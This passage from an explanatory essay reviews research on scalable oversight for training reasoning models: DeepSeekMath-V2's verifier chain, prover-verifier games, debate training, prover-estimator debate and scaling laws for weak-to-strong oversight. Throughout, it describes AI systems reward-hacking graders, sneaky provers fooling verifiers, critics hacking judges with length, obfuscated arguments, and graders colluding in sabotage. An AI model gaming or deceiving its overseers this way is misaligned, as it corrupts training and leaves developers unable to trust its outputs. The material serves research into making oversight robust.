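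Other steps, such as opening a fifth web page, are hard to judge without knowing the agent's reasons, which the annotators who worked with Rahman and colleagues could read. A developer could require the agent to explain each action to the grader in a short note. The reward would put pressure on these notes, and they might become more persuasive than accurate. The private reasoning would be under less pressure, so a monitor could compare it with the notes and report any that don't match. This protects the reasoning only if the monitor's findings don't affect the reward.

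Step grading loses more of its influence in mathematics. In the original experiments, the written solution was the model's reasoning, so grading the solution also graded the reasoning. A reasoning model may instead try several approaches in private and then present a tidy proof. A step grader can check every line of that proof, but it no longer influences which approaches the model tries first or when it gives one up.

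## Whether checking the graders stops the gaming

When a model learns to exploit its step grader, developers can add a second grader that checks the first. The main objection is that this only moves the problem, because every grader has to learn from something:

1. A grader that learned from final results predicts results, so training on its scores rewards whatever produces those results.
2. A grader that learned from human approval copies the raters' blind spots, and training reinforces steps that exploit them.
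3. A grader that learned from another AI's approval inherits that AI's errors, and the same three possibilities apply to the other AI.

However many AI levels lie in between, the chain ends in results or in human approval, and the flaws there reach the system being trained. This is a regress argument, because each answer raises the original question again. It relies on four assumptions, all of them open to dispute:

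- Checking a grader is as hard as doing the grader's job. If finding a flaw in a long proof takes a day but confirming a reported flaw takes ten minutes, the work gets easier at each level until people can do it reliably.
- The grader may gain from giving high scores. It gains nothing if its own reward comes from matching independent labels, or from defeating the system it grades.
- The graders make the same mistakes as each other and as the system. Two graders that each miss 10% of bad steps let through 10% if they miss the same ones, but only 1% if their misses are independent.
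- Nothing outside the chain can settle a dispute. In mathematics, a formal proof often can.

### Checking the faults a grader reports

DeepSeek, which had avoided learned graders for R1's mathematics, later used one to train a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs often have no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on checking work being easier than doing it.

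Their verifier reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They then trained the verifier with

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

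where format is 1 if the response contains both a list of faults and a score, and 0 otherwise. This reward has a loophole. If the experts gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns full reward, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist.

To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score, and its verdict multiplies the verifier's reward:

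reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis

A verifier that invents a fault now loses its reward even when its score is right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the rise could come from the verifier exploiting the meta-verifier.

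The finished proofs provide better evidence, because experts graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of the model's own checks.

The proof writer also had to grade its own work, with the verifier as the standard:

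reward = 0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the self-analysis

The formula rewards a writer for reporting a fault only if the verifier also finds it. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a writer that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing, while one that describes the faults accurately can earn 0.24. But if the verifier misses a fault and gives the proof 1, a writer that reports the fault and gives itself 0 earns only 0.76, while one that doesn't report it can earn 1.

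At first, the top of this chain relied on experts' labels. As the proofs got harder, the researchers automated the labeling. They generated many analyses of each proof and used repeated meta-verification to decide which reported faults were real. They labeled a proof 1 if no analysis found a real fault. This procedure entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. Even so, if every analysis misses a fault, the proof is labeled 1 and the next verifier learns to accept that fault.

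Later systems adopted the same idea. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses a meta-verifier when judging images, and found that marking a fault with a box worked better than describing it in words. *ProofVerifier* (2026) labels proofs by agreement among several models and has people audit the labels, which cut annotation work more than twelvefold.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) bases the meta-verifier's reward on expert judgments and accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it. If the checks are independent and each has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, together they catch it 94% of the time. But if each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, together they reject about a third of sound proofs. Repeating the check also doesn't help with kinds of flaws the model can't recognize.

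### Criticizing the critics

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each level. The researchers gave 32 college graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some people answered alone. Others read two answers, with the reasoning behind them, and then gave their own answer, which the researchers call a critique. At the next level, people also read two critiques before answering.

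A critique of critiques uses five people's work, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among five people who answered alone:

| Task (64 questions) | One person alone | Majority of five people | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
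| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

The critics did better on every task, but on the last two they gained only one or two questions, since each question is worth 1.6 points.

The researchers then replaced the lower levels with AI models that were better at the tasks than the participants. People who read the models' answers usually did better than the models had. Adding a third level of criticism made people less accurate in three of four settings, so extra levels can soon stop helping.

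AI critics did worse. When a small Google model, Gemma 2, read two wrong answers, it found the right answer 13.6% of the time. At the next level, when both critiques it read were wrong, it succeeded 4.8% of the time, and at the level after that, 2.7%. These models are old and small, and stronger ones may do better. But each extra level mostly repeated the mistakes that both of its inputs shared. None of the models had been trained to mislead its critics, as a system rewarded by them would be.

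### Training against a grader that fights back

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried adversarial training in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct, then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They trained the next verifier on both provers' solutions and repeated the cycle.

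Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. The researchers also trained separate attackers. After the first round, none of them managed within 8,000 updates to beat a verifier that had used about 1/100 of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The solutions also became easier for people to check in 45 seconds. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only on right answers, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the tax by having a separate model rewrite finished solutions in a form that is easier to check, but does not test the rewritten solutions on people.

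The game depends on known final answers to teach the verifier what is right and to determine which role a solution serves. It therefore makes a grader harder to fool where outcomes are available, but doesn't remove the need for those outcomes.

Debate can work without known answers because its critic earns reward by exposing flaws in the system's solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, using a weaker, frozen model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

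Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A solver rewarded using an actual answer check reached 77.3%.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge. They report that a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues found this, with spurious critiques that got worse during training.

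### When nobody can find the flaw

A person can't read a very long argument in full, so in recursive debate one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks a doubtful one, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone.

Suppose a quick test shows that a huge number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of the ten claims must be false, but nobody can tell which without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

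*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job. The prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and if right earns a reward proportional to the error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate. For the ten ranges, the estimator can say that one of them contains a factor and give each a probability of 10%. If the prover can't tell which range it is, the estimate it picks will usually be off by only ten percentage points, and by one point after another such split, so a dishonest prover gains almost nothing.

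The researchers prove that an honest prover can win, and that an estimator can keep a dishonest one from profiting on average. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The honest prover must know the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument.
- The argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.
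- The human judgment in the last round must be right.
- Training must actually reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

Only the honest prover needs stability, so without it the protocol rejects some true claims but doesn't start accepting false ones. However, the honest prover's guaranteed reward can be small. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split the claim. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4, and with two splits the guaranteed reward is 1/64. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10, and with two splits the guaranteed reward is 1/1,000. The protocol therefore suits weighing evidence better than checking a chain of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims.

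The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The definition of stability in the first preprint caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors have since corrected. The corrected theorem still assumes that human judgment is correct, so it does nothing about human blind spots.

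### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones. They used four games, each between a checker and a system trying to get past it, and gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. The checker's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − checker's rating) / 400))

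A checker rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers also estimated how ratings in each game rise with a model's general ability. From these trends, they calculated the checker's chances against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of levels:

| Game | Checker's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
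| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Random guessing wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is hardly a success. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

Extra levels mean that a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every level has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger in general ability than the first checker, and ratings in the game rise one point for each point of general ability. The best number of levels depends on whether the game favors the checker when both sides are equally able:

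| Levels | Checker has a 400-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

More levels of checking help only if checking is easier than evading the check, and only up to a point. If neither is easier, each new level adds another way to fail. In the backdoor game, the saboteur gains more from extra ability than the checker does, so two levels work best over a certain range, beyond which one level is better.

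The multiplication assumes that the levels are independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes at one level may affect the next. The models were also only following instructions to deceive, and a system trained against its checker would probably deceive it more successfully.

### Graders that share the system's weaknesses

Graders and the systems they grade often come from the same model. In DeepSeek's project, the proof writer started as a copy of the verifier, and the final model did both jobs. Shao and colleagues wanted the model to be "explicitly aware of its reward function", so that it would fix faults before submitting a proof. But a model trained this way may also learn which faults the grader misses.

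In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover ended up accurate but hard to check. They suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

A grader could also let bad work through on purpose. If a system has a hidden goal, a grader built from the same model may share it and approve sabotage without the two communicating. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding the critic for objecting. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, however, one model played both roles and the two rewards always added up to 1, so the model's total reward was the same whoever won. Only training each role on its own reward gave the critic a reason to object. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might work together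 to deceive the judge.

Collusion requires two systems with the same aim, but an honest overseer can cause a similar failure by relying on a stronger AI that it can't check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied weak judges that read a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem, along with a critic's opinion. In three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

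In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked much less of the work once it had the critic's opinion, which it treated as evidence instead of a claim to verify. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a decline that could be due to chance.

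Deferring can still be sensible. If the stronger AI is right 95% of the time and the overseer 70%, deferring gives better labels on average. But the overseer then can't notice the stronger AI's errors in the other 5% of cases, and training will teach the AI being judged to exploit them. If the stronger AI learned from final results, deferring to it can also let hacks through, as in MONA's prediction market example. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The first test requires tasks with known answers.

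### Whether the problem returns in full

A verifier, a meta-verifier and eight repeated checks combine into a single function that scores the text of a system in training. Training raises that score wherever it can. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, even a critic meant to protect the judge learned to exploit the judge. On this view, adding graders changes which exploit the system finds but can't rule exploits out.

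Formal proof doesn't fully answer this objection. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean proofs to decide whether to reward an answer that models voted for, since training on majority votes alone can collapse. But models can still exploit loose formal statements, a problem also noted in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). And for most agent tasks and research plans, the final check is human approval.

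The best reply is that a grader's mistakes are a smaller problem than the multi-step plans that step rewards were meant to discourage. A system can't influence the grader's labels if they came from experts judging other work, and if training rewards each step separately, the system can exploit the grader's mistakes only in the step being graded. Graders can also become harder to exploit, as they did in the prover-verifier game.

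For mathematics and code, the evidence favors this reply. DeepSeek used its verifier as the reward, and experts still judged most of the resulting competition proofs correct. But all of these experiments used tasks where researchers could eventually establish the right answer. Where they can't, a grader that resists exploitation for longer delays the gaming, but the developer can't tell when it starts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the reward kept rising after the solver had started to get worse, and the researchers could see the decline only because they had the answers.
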